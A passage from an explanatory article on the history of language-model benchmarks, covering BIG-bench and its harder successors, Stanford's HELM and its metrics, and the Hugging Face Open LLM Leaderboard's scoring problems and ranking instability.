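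Wei and colleagues had looked at three such tasks. The loss on the correct option fell steadily as models grew, even while accuracy stayed near chance. This seems to support Schaeffer's side, but the loss on the wrong options fell too, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at the model size where accuracy began to rise. Until then, the falling loss on the correct option did not reflect progress at telling right answers from wrong ones. One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so the evidence is thin.

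Both sides agreed that a smooth metric would be most valuable if it let researchers forecast the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had explained jumps after the fact, but Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that they had not shown how to predict which metrics would rise abruptly, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable." Researchers have since developed several forecasting methods. According to Berti and colleagues, a model's loss during training predicts many of its later task scores, but this relationship can fail when the tasks differ from the training data.

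The debate has also moved from scores to models' internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that the best evidence would be an internal mechanism that explains the ability. Most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have not been tested this way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models that appear on several continuous measures at once, so an all-or-nothing metric could not have caused them. Sudden changes do seem to occur in language models, but a sudden rise in a BIG-bench score is weak evidence of one, particularly when the task requires a long, exact answer.

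### Why the whole collection fell out of use

BIG-bench supplied the data for this dispute, but it never became a routine test the way MMLU did, partly because it was harder to run. An evaluator can run MMLU with one kind of prompt and one scoring rule. The full BIG-bench has hundreds of separate tasks, some of which are programs that query the model repeatedly or need its output probabilities, which are often undisclosed. The tasks also used dozens of metrics, so there was no obvious single score to put in an announcement.

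Hundreds of people contributed tasks, and the quality was uneven. The list that Wei and colleagues sorted has five versions of simple arithmetic. Three tasks had too few examples to classify, and three had incomplete results. Two versions of the same bias test, BBQ Lite, were placed in different groups because scores rose steadily with model size on one and fell on the other. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used BIG-bench results as data and kept 134 tasks after filtering out, among others, those with fewer than 100 examples and those on which every model scored zero.

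OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. A later test of 19 tasks, quoted by jmason.ie, found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce large portions of the code for several of them, including simple arithmetic. It could also reproduce the canary string, as could Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The string is weaker evidence of training on the benchmark than the code is, because it also appears on web pages that discuss BIG-bench without containing any of its questions.

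The organizers had called BIG-bench a "living benchmark" that would keep accepting tasks. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects, listed the repository's last change as July 2024.

### BIG-Bench Hard

Long before that, most researchers had switched to a much smaller set of tasks. Although the original average across tasks was below the human level, the strongest model in the BIG-bench results already beat the average rater on about 65% of the tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*. In October 2022, Suzgun and colleagues kept only the tasks on which no model had beaten the average rater. They also removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score, or any metric other than exact match or multiple choice, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). This left 23 tasks, which they named BIG-Bench Hard,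 or BBH.

BBH has 6,511 questions. Most tasks have 250, but logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects have 750 each. In other tasks, the model evaluates true-or-false expressions, counts objects, or decides whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. At least seven tasks have only two answer options.

Many of these tasks involve several steps, and GPT-3 and Google's models, including PaLM, could not beat the average rater when they had to answer directly. Suzgun and colleagues therefore wrote solved examples that included the reasoning, and this chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of large models considerably. Small models often benefit less, and Wei notes that they can do worse with chain of thought than when they answer directly, probably because they go wrong partway through a long argument.

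*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* replaced the reasoning in the examples with logically invalid steps and found a similar improvement on BBH. The gains therefore did not come simply from models copying good logic, and much of the benefit apparently came from being prompted to write out steps at all. The result also complicates BBH's original message, because a task that seemed too hard for a model with one prompt could be manageable with another.

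BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) became the usual test of general reasoning, and Hugging Face later included it in the Open LLM Leaderboard. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on it.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Google DeepMind responded with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH, 2025), which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new tasks require, for example, longer chains of deduction or keeping track of objects through a long text. Each task has 200 questions except one with 120, for a total of 4,520.

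The scoring rule changed too. BBEH uses a harmonic mean of the task scores, adjusted so that a zero on one task doesn't reduce the whole result to zero. Before the adjustment, the harmonic mean of n scores is:

n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

A model that scores 80% on three tasks and 5% on a fourth has a plain average of 61.3% but a harmonic mean of 16.8%. The harmonic mean penalizes a model heavily for any skill it lacks, which suits a test of general reasoning. It also makes the overall score sensitive to one badly designed task or one that a model fails because of formatting.

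In the first results, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, a type trained to write long chains of thought before answering, scored 44.8%. Their plain averages were 23.9% and 54.2%, so the low headline scores are partly due to the averaging method, especially for the general-purpose model.

Answer formats have also caused trouble. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) tested several open-weight models on BBEH. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 20.3% of the questions right by plain accuracy, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B got 19.1%. But the harness could not find a final answer in 58.3% of GPT-OSS's replies, compared with 4.3% of Llama's. Although the two scores were nearly equal, most of GPT-OSS's failures were replies with no readable answer, while most of Llama's were wrong answers. Counting only the replies with a readable answer, GPT-OSS was right about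 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. Some of that gap may come from GPT-OSS finishing mainly the easier questions, since its replies were typically nine times as long.

Researchers were still using BBEH in September 2026, when *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reported results with the harmonic mean. The highest score on LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page is 74.4%, from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. The page has only nine entries and does not state which average it uses. The score is 20 points above the best model in the first results if it is a plain average, and almost 30 points above if it is a harmonic mean.

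## 2022: HELM and measuring more than accuracy

BIG-bench collected tasks that its contributors proposed and, like most earlier benchmarks, usually gave each task one score for correctness. In November 2022, five months after BIG-bench's release, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published HELM. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first listed what people might want from a language model, then picked tests to cover as much of the list as they could and named what was missing, such as languages other than English. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) wrote that HELM aimed to clarify the models' risks as well as their capabilities.

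### The grid of scenarios and metrics

A scenario in HELM combines a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about Wikipedia articles in English. The main test has 16 core scenarios. Nine involve answering questions, including MMLU, though HELM used only five of its 57 subjects. In two others, the model ranks passages for a search query, and in another two it summarizes news articles. In the last three, the model judges whether a film review is positive, detects toxic comments, or sorts miscellaneous texts such as bank customers' queries.

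For each scenario, HELM covers up to seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right, or how closely its reply matches a reference answer |
| Calibration | How well the model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the input has typos or other small changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the input switches to another dialect or social group |
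| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions social groups or links them with stereotypes |
| Toxicity | The share of the model's replies that an automatic detector flags as abusive |
| Efficiency | The time and energy the model needs |

To measure calibration, the harness sorts a model's answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. If the model's average confidence in a group is 90% but only 70% of those answers are correct, the gap is 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap over the ten groups. To measure robustness and fairness, the harness makes altered copies of each question and counts the model's worst result. A model that answers the original correctly but fails on a copy with a misspelling gets no credit for that question.

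The bias metric counts words. If a model's text has five male terms and two female ones, their shares are 5/7 and 2/7. The bias score is the distance of each share from one half, which is 0.214 here and would be zero for an even split. By this measure, an accurate summary of an article about a men's football team is biased. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that future measures allow for bias in the source document.

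HELM covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and seven metrics. Most of the other 14 make no sense to measure. For example, measuring toxicity on MMLU would be pointless when a model answers each question with a single letter. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, including reasoning, reproducing copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

### Thirty models under the same conditions

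Before HELM, comparing two models often meant comparing results from different tests. On average, a model had published results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, or about three. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common in their original papers. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organizations on the same scenarios with the same prompts, usually with five solved examples, and raised the coverage to 96.0%. The rest was missing because of technical problems, such as models that did not return the probabilities certain scenarios need. The project took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

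The 30 models HELM tested did not include Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM, because Google and DeepMind had not given outsiders access. The comparison therefore lacked some of the strongest models of 2022.

Identical prompts also turned out to be less neutral than they sound. Liang and colleagues tried three ways of posing multiple-choice questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Meta's OPT and Anthropic's model got these scores:

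| Way of posing the question | OPT (175B) | Anthropic (52B) |
|---|---|---|
| Score each option separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, corrected for how probable the option is on its own | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| List all options and ask for a letter | 30.9% | 69.6% |

Scoring the options separately would make the two models about equal, or put OPT slightly ahead, while listing the options would put Anthropic's model almost 39 points ahead. If each model used the method that suited it best, the gap would be 11 points. Liang and colleagues wrote that this raised fundamental questions about whether uniform conditions are fair.

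The choice of solved examples made little difference for most models, but on one set of questions from Google searches, the original GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples. HELM averaged scores over three sets of examples to reduce this noise.

### How the metrics move together

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions, came first in accuracy, robustness and fairness. These three metrics were very strongly correlated across all models and scenarios, partly because HELM's robustness and fairness scores are accuracy scores on slightly altered questions. Liang and colleagues also thought the correlation depended partly on how they had measured robustness and fairness.

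A second robustness test supports this suspicion. It used contrast sets, which researchers had already made for two scenarios by hand-editing the text so that the correct answer changed. On film reviews, typos and similar automatic changes lowered the accuracy of Tsinghua University's GLM by only 1.7 points, but the contrast set lowered it from 95.6% to 86.9%. On a set of yes/no questions, GPT-J got 55% right in the ordinary test and 3.6% when it also had to handle the edited versions. It had apparently been guessing, or responding to something in the passage other than the fact that decided the answer.

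Even automatic changes sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% with the changes.

The other metrics did not follow accuracy so closely. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, though both test common sense. Models that did better on fairness were often more biased in how often they mentioned men and women. This is possible because the fairness score is based on correct answers and the bias score on the words a model chooses. Efficiency was only weakly related to accuracy, and toxicity was so rare in the core scenarios that it hardly distinguished the models.

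One of the most worrying results came from BBQ, a separate bias test that includes questions the text gives too little information to answer. On these questions, only the three models with the highest overall BBQ accuracy made errors that leaned toward common social stereotypes. The most accurate, text-davinci-002, scored 89.5%, but accuracy does not measure this bias.

### The mean win rate and its flaw

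Liang and colleagues declined to combine all this into one score. They argued that no single formula could suit everyone, since a company putting a model on a phone would care more about speed than other users. They conceded that single numbers are useful in practice, and compared them to GDP and calorie counts.

HELM nevertheless needed some way to order the models in its tables, and it used the mean win rate. This is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios:

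mean win rate = average over scenarios of (models beaten / other models in the comparison)

The advantage is that the scenarios don't need to share a unit. An exam percentage and a measure of overlap between two summaries can't be meaningfully averaged, but one can count how many models did worse on each. The drawback is that the result depends on which models are compared.

Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on the third. Models C and D then join the leaderboard. Both score below A and B on the first two tasks, but above A and below B on the third.

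| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 70.0 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 63 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 67.7 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 62 | – | 0.44 | 57.3 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 61 | – | 0.11 | 50.3 |

With four models, A beats all three others on the first two tasks and none on the third, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67 as before. B beats two of the three on each of the first two tasks and all three on the third, so its rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 0.78. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and the two added models are weaker overall. The same reversal can happen in elections that use the Borda count, where candidates get points for every rival ranked below them.

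HELM's comparison group changed often. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) used 37 models from one version of HELM and found seven more in the next. Those additions could make a mean win rate quoted from the earlier version out of date, even if nobody had retested the model. In November 2022, text-davinci-002's lead was fairly secure because it won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy, but models close together in the middle of the table could easily change order.

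Mean win rates also don't reflect the size of each win. On HellaSwag, text-davinci-002 beat the second-best model by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error for a test of at most 1,000 questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it won by about 26 points, but both results count as one win. Question answering also makes up nine of the 16 core scenarios, so it determines more than half of the overall result.

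### HELM Lite

In December 2023, CRFM released *HELM Lite*, a much smaller version of HELM. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) described the original as "quite heavyweight" and limited the new one to capabilities. It has ten scenarios, including new ones in medicine, law and translation, and uses one set of solved examples instead of three.

HELM Lite dropped calibration because many companies no longer let users see their models' probabilities. It dropped robustness and fairness because the original HELM's simple tests of them, which used typos and dialect changes, had tracked accuracy so closely. Cutting those tests was a sensible way to save money, but HELM Lite also left out the two scenarios with contrast sets, where robustness scores had provided information that accuracy did not.

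GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it followed instructions less well. HELM Lite marks a correct answer as wrong if it comes in the wrong format. The team justified this by saying that programs reading the output need a predictable format, though it would matter little to someone chatting with the model. The top model also varied by scenario. For instance, Llama 2 led on questions answered from memory, and a model from the company Writer led on translation.

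HELM Lite needed less computation than the 42-scenario original, which made it practical for outside researchers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a study of how models can cheat on public tests, used it for that reason.

### Checking developers' MMLU scores

By 2024, developers were announcing MMLU scores that came from different prompts and sometimes from internal versions of a model. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google reported 71.8%, while outside researchers got 65.2%, both with five examples. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM published its own results for 25 models on all 57 subjects, with the same five examples per subject for every model. It got 70.0% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Some of the other results were:

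| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2% | 78.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

All eight models that outsiders could use only through a company's interface scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open-weight models, 13 scored higher, and the average difference was +0.5 points.

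Developers of closed models may have chosen more favorable prompts, and outsiders could not check this. But HELM's procedure may also have put these models at a disadvantage. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences, so CRFM had to add an instruction to reply with a single letter, and Anthropic's interface rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2. For GPT-4, the two scores came from different versions of the model. HELM's figures are better for comparing models because anyone can inspect the prompts and replies, but they are not necessarily closer to a model's best possible performance.

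Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Claude 2.1 was 0.9 points ahead of Mixtral 8x22B by the developers' figures and 4.3 points behind it in HELM. HELM's website also had a second set of MMLU scores from HELM Lite, which still used only five subjects, so "the HELM score for MMLU" could mean either.

### HELM Capabilities and maintenance mode

CRFM launched the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025 and switched from the mean win rate to a mean score, the average of a model's results across the tests. Unlike a win rate, a mean score doesn't depend on which other models are listed, so in the example above A would stay at 70.0 and B at 67.7 if other models were added. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, scored 0.786.

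The switch brought back a problem that the mean win rate had avoided. In 2023, the HELM Lite team had called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". The Arabic average combines school exams, a grammar test, a safety test and answers graded by another model, and a one-point gain may represent very different amounts of progress on each. The mean score is still probably the better choice for a public leaderboard, because readers can at least compare new results with old ones.

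HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software running as best they can but add no new features or leaderboard results. The existing leaderboards stay online. Some tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or withdraw old models. CRFM gave no reason for the decision, though it mentioned a "lack of bandwidth" when explaining why the maintainers could no longer support research collaborations.

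### Why one accuracy figure remained the habit

Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that their results might overwhelm readers. Results for up to 98 combinations of scenario and metric per model are useful to someone who knows what the model is for and can decide which ones matter. Someone reading about a new model usually has no particular use in mind and wants to know whether it is better than the last one.

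The extra metrics also gave such a reader little reason to look further. Models ranked mostly the same on robustness and fairness as they did on accuracy, and toxicity was close to zero. The important exceptions, such as the stereotypes in BBQ or GPT-J's collapse on edited questions, appeared in individual results and would disappear in almost any average.

HELM's summary number, the mean win rate, was also hard to use elsewhere. A developer cannot calculate it without other models' results, and a rate of 0.78 means little without a list of the models compared, whereas an MMLU percentage makes sense without one. CRFM's MMLU leaderboard made those percentages more reliable, but it also gave people another reason to quote them.

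Measurement beyond accuracy continued under the HELM name. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists separate leaderboards for areas such as medicine, finance and compliance with regulations, and the HELM Lite team left safety to a joint project with the industry group MLCommons. The 2022 paper had opposed this kind of separation, arguing that metrics kept apart from accuracy become second-class. By December 2023, the HELM Lite team was citing the simplicity of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard as an inspiration.

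## 2023: The Open LLM Leaderboard and the trouble with a single ranking

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face opened in 2023, gave each model a single average score and a rank, whereas HELM presented a grid of results. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, one of the company's teams had wanted to reproduce and compare several published results and found it nearly impossible. Developers reported scores without the code used to produce them, mostly from prompts and settings that suited their own models. The team decided to run the models itself, giving each one the same questions in the same order.

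### How a model got its rank

Anyone could submit an open-weight model, and Hugging Face ran the models in order of submission whenever its research cluster had spare computing time. It tested them with a fixed version of the LM Evaluation Harness, open-source software from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, so that a model from May and a model from October would face the same prompts and scoring. Hugging Face also published the command it used, so outsiders could repeat a test by filling in the model's name and version. Models had to work with a stable release of the company's Transformers library, because Hugging Face didn't want to run strangers' code on its cluster.

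The leaderboard started with four tests and later settled on six:

| Test | What it asks for | Solved examples in the prompt | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answers to grade-school science questions | 25 | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense inference | 10 | 25% |
| MMLU | Exam answers in 57 subjects | 5 | 25% |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that don't repeat common falsehoods | 0 | 25% |
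| WinoGrande | Common-sense reasoning about ambiguous sentences | 5 | 50% |
| GSM8K | Solutions to school mathematics problems | 5 | about 0% |

In *add new evals to the leaderboard*, a change to the site's code, Habib noted that TruthfulQA was actually six-shot, though listed as zero-shot, because the harness always put six examples in the prompt.

The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their scores. A model that guessed every answer would average 25, but the tests did not carry equal weight above chance. The gap between guessing and a perfect score was 50 points on WinoGrande and 100 on GSM8K, so GSM8K could separate two models by about twice as many points.

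More than two million people visited the leaderboard in the ten months before June 2024, and about 300,000 a month used it or joined its discussions. By then Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,400 models. In the thread *Archive of the last leaderboard*, a user who could no longer find the old results said they were "heavily reliant" on them for work. A user named Weyaxi ran a tool, leaderboard-results-to-modelcard, that let developers show their scores on the pages where people choose and download models. mrfakename (2023) updated it in *Remove DROP* when a faulty test came off the leaderboard. However, Hugging Face noticed that the community made little use of many models, including some at the top produced by more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

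### One exam, three scores

In June 2023 the top model on the leaderboard was Meta's LLaMA-65B. Its MMLU score there was 48.8%, but Meta had published 63.4%. Users asked about the gap in a public thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. One had run MMLU with HELM's code and got roughly Meta's result. The person who had run MMLU for Meta's paper then posted the prompt format. Hugging Face tested eight models with three programs: HELM's code, the EleutherAI harness, and the original code from MMLU's creators, which Meta had adapted.

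The prompts were almost the same. The original and HELM started with a line naming the subject, which the harness left out. HELM and the harness wrote "Question:" before the question, and the harness also wrote "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed much more in how they determined the model's answer.

One of the questions is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option is A, "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". Option D is "It reduced global use of the US dollar".

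- The original code compares only the four letters, so the model gets the point if A is the most probable of them.
- HELM has the model generate its answer, so A must be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, adding up the log probability of every token in each.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness | Harness minus original |
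|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% | −0.9 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% | +9.6 |

The first two columns are close because, after five solved examples, a model nearly always answers with a letter. With identical prompts, HELM's score could never be higher than the original's, since a letter that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also the most probable of the four letters. HELM's score was higher for five of the eight models, so something besides the scoring rule must have had a small effect, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the examples.

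The third column needs more explanation. When a program compares letters, all four candidates are one token long and have no content of their own, so the comparison mostly reflects which option the model favors. When it compares complete answers, the wording counts too. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives a probability of 0.80 to each of the 12 words in option A and 0.75 to each of the eight words in option D:

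A: 0.80¹² = 0.069

D: 0.75⁸ = 0.100

D wins because it is shorter, although the model finds A's words more probable one by one and might well have chosen the letter A. Dividing each log probability by the number of tokens would put A back in front. The leaderboard made a correction for length on ARC and HellaSwag, but its documentation lists plain accuracy for MMLU. (Hugging Face described the scored text as the letter plus the answer, while a participant in the thread who spoke for the harness described it as the answer alone. The words count either way.)

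Scoring by complete answer lowers the score of a model that knows the answer and can identify it by letter. It can help a weak model that hasn't learned to connect letters with options but has some sense of which answer sounds right. Three of the weakest models scored close to chance by letter and 33% to 35% by complete answer. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points by letter to 19 by complete answer.

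The choice of scoring also changed the models' order. Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, trailed LLaMA-65B by 7.8 points under the original scoring and led it by 3.9 under the harness. Hugging Face did not explain why Falcon-40B's score fell so much less than the LLaMA models' scores. One participant in the thread had argued that the absolute numbers didn't matter, because every model got the same prompt and the scores would still show their relative quality. The harness participant agreed that the choice shouldn't matter, adding that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks."

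A volunteer rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models, which it expected to take several weeks.

### The full stop that broke DROP

In late 2023, Hugging Face added WinoGrande, GSM8K and DROP to its leaderboard. In DROP, the model reads a paragraph and must count, sort or calculate with the facts in it. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's output and the correct answer, and extra words lower it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's post about the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, traced the low scores to two faults.

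The first was in how the harness cleaned up text before comparing it. In one example the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then started a new passage about a census, imitating the solved examples in its prompt. The harness split the text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece. When it then converted numbers to a standard form, the 10 in the answer key became 10.0, but the model's "10" didn't change because it was still attached to a word. The harness found no match between the two and gave the model no credit.

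The second fault was that the harness cut off the model's output at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 became 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. Good models also lost points because they had learned the format of the examples. They answered, went on to write the next passage, and were cut off only at the end of its first sentence. A correct one-word answer followed by nine other words gets an F1 score of about 18 out of 100.

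Hugging Face tried cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead. DROP scores then correlated with the models' other results, as expected, but the change could not restore the missing decimals. A proper fix required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the update with the three new tests had already taken eight years of GPU time. The harness had also copied DROP's official code faithfully, so someone would first have to write a better scorer. Hugging Face removed the test after about three weeks, during which a model that should have scored 60 on DROP but got 10 lost about seven points from its seven-test average.

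A similar fault in GSM8K lasted until the second version of the leaderboard replaced the test in 2024. The harness cut answers off at a colon, which penalized models that explained their work at length. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but later did reasonably well on harder mathematics. A model that deserved 60 on GSM8K and got zero lost ten points from its six-test average, easily enough to hide a good model. The second version also had trouble scoring mathematics, and Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on the subject in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

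### Moving the ranks on purpose

The scoring errors on MMLU and DROP were accidental, but in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) deliberately changed the test to see how far the ranks would move. They ran 11 open-weight models on MMLU, mostly without solved examples, and repeated some experiments on ARC. They replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols such as œ and §, shuffled the options, put the correct answer in the same position every time, and changed the scoring method. One method was cloze scoring, in which the model is not shown the list of options and the harness scores each answer as a continuation of the question.

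The table gives the MMLU scores of five of the models, with their rank among the 11 in brackets:

| Model | Normal | Rare symbols | Cloze | Correct answer always A | Correct answer always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4% (1) | 67.0% (1) | 49.3% (1) | 66.2% (2) | 75.2% (1) |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4% (2) | 62.6% (2) | 48.7% (2) | 56.5% (4) | 67.4% (3) |
| Yi-6B | 61.1% (3) | 47.6% (7) | 42.4% (8) | 62.5% (3) | 64.4% (4) |
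| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4% (10) | 43.3% (8) | 40.4% (11) | 30.8% (11) | 69.4% (2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% (11) | 29.8% (11) | 40.8% (9) | 66.4% (1) | 30.4% (11) |

Alzahrani and colleagues reported shifts of up to eight places, such as Llama 2 7B Chat's rise from tenth to second when the correct answer was always B. But in their own scores, Llama 2 7B moves further, from last to first, when the answer is always A, because it tends to choose A whatever the question. Both results are evidence of such bias, but no evaluator would build a test with every correct answer in the same position.

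Switching the scoring method to cloze is a more realistic change, since cloze was the usual method for ARC. It reversed the order of 13 of the 55 pairs of models. It also narrowed the gaps between their scores, as the harness had done in 2023. Yi-34B lost 24 points and Llama 2 7B only one, which left all 11 models within nine points of each other. The two strongest models kept their places under both cloze and rare symbols, and most of the changes in rank were lower down. Yi-6B fell furthest of the models in the table. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they could not check this without its training data.

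Some of their other evidence is weaker. Their comparison of rankings with shuffled options covers only three subjects, whose questions they had checked by hand for answers like "all of the above". Those subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so each model's score has a margin of error of five or six points, and most of the 11 models scored below 41% even before the shuffling. When they shuffled the options across the full exam, every model lost accuracy, but none moved more than two places. They also reported losses of 11 to 28 points when the correct answer was in the same position in every solved example, but they seem to have compared scores on the three subjects with scores on the full exam. Most of the differences are under five points when measured against the same models' ordinary scores on the three subjects.

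Removing the subject line from the prompt changed no model's score by more than 0.6 points. The harness had left out that line in 2023, but this can hardly explain LLaMA-65B's 15-point loss. Ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" or using examples from other subjects also had little effect on the models' ranking.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommended a hybrid method, in which the model sees all the options and the harness scores the full text of each, corrected for length. Except for that correction, this is much like the method Hugging Face had just abandoned. The hybrid method reduced the models' preference for particular answer positions, but Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledged that it did not make rankings fully stable.

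### Newer models and better scoring

The rankings of later models also depend on how they are tested. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, the leaderboard's original four tests. Each model answered every question under 26 setups that combined different option orders, prompt formats and scoring methods. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89%, and four different models came first in at least one setup.

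Two of those four wins were by one and three questions, so they were effectively ties. Of the other 24 setups, Gemma 4 31B won 16 and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B won eight, usually by around 100 questions or more. Which of the two won often depended on how the options were labeled. Gemma won under all six option orders when the labels were plain letters, and Qwen won under all six when they were digits. Under cloze scoring, Gemma dropped to ninth or tenth, while Mixtral 8x7B, normally 11th of the 12, finished within three questions of first place both times.

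Parupudi also measured how many answers stayed correct when only one thing changed. On average, the answers to 60% of all questions stayed correct under every option order, 40% under every prompt format and 31% under every scoring method. These tests are strict because a single failure in any setup counts against the model. Parupudi did not use solved examples, which can make a model's answers more consistent, and did not separate wrong answers from replies that the program couldn't read.

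Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) offered a rival explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?*, arguing that much of the instability comes from rigid scoring and not from the models. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the prompt. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions. They then had the model write out its answer and used a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check it against the answer key. Gemma 2 averaged 90% with this method, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

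Human checkers broadly agreed with the second model's verdicts. They gave the same verdict on the model's answer under all 12 prompts for 86% of a sample of ARC questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. The correlation between rankings of the four models on GPQA Diamond reached only 0.50, even with the better scoring. The scoring method therefore explains most of the variation between prompts on easy questions, but on hard ones, where a model is often unsure, the wording of the prompt can change the answer itself.

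Rewording MMLU's questions lowers models' scores but has little effect on their ranking. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, and 23 models lost an average of 7.7 points. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98. Some of the drop probably comes from substitutions that made questions unclear. In one published example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which could confuse a student too. But all the models faced the same altered questions, and most lost similar amounts, whereas a change of scoring method can lower one model's score by 15 points and another's by three. Kostić and colleagues found that rankings changed more on two other tests: SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and AMEGA, which asks for free-form answers about medical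 cases. With synonyms the correlations were 0.93 and 0.89, and with rearranged sentences they were 0.87 on both.

### The case for one open setup

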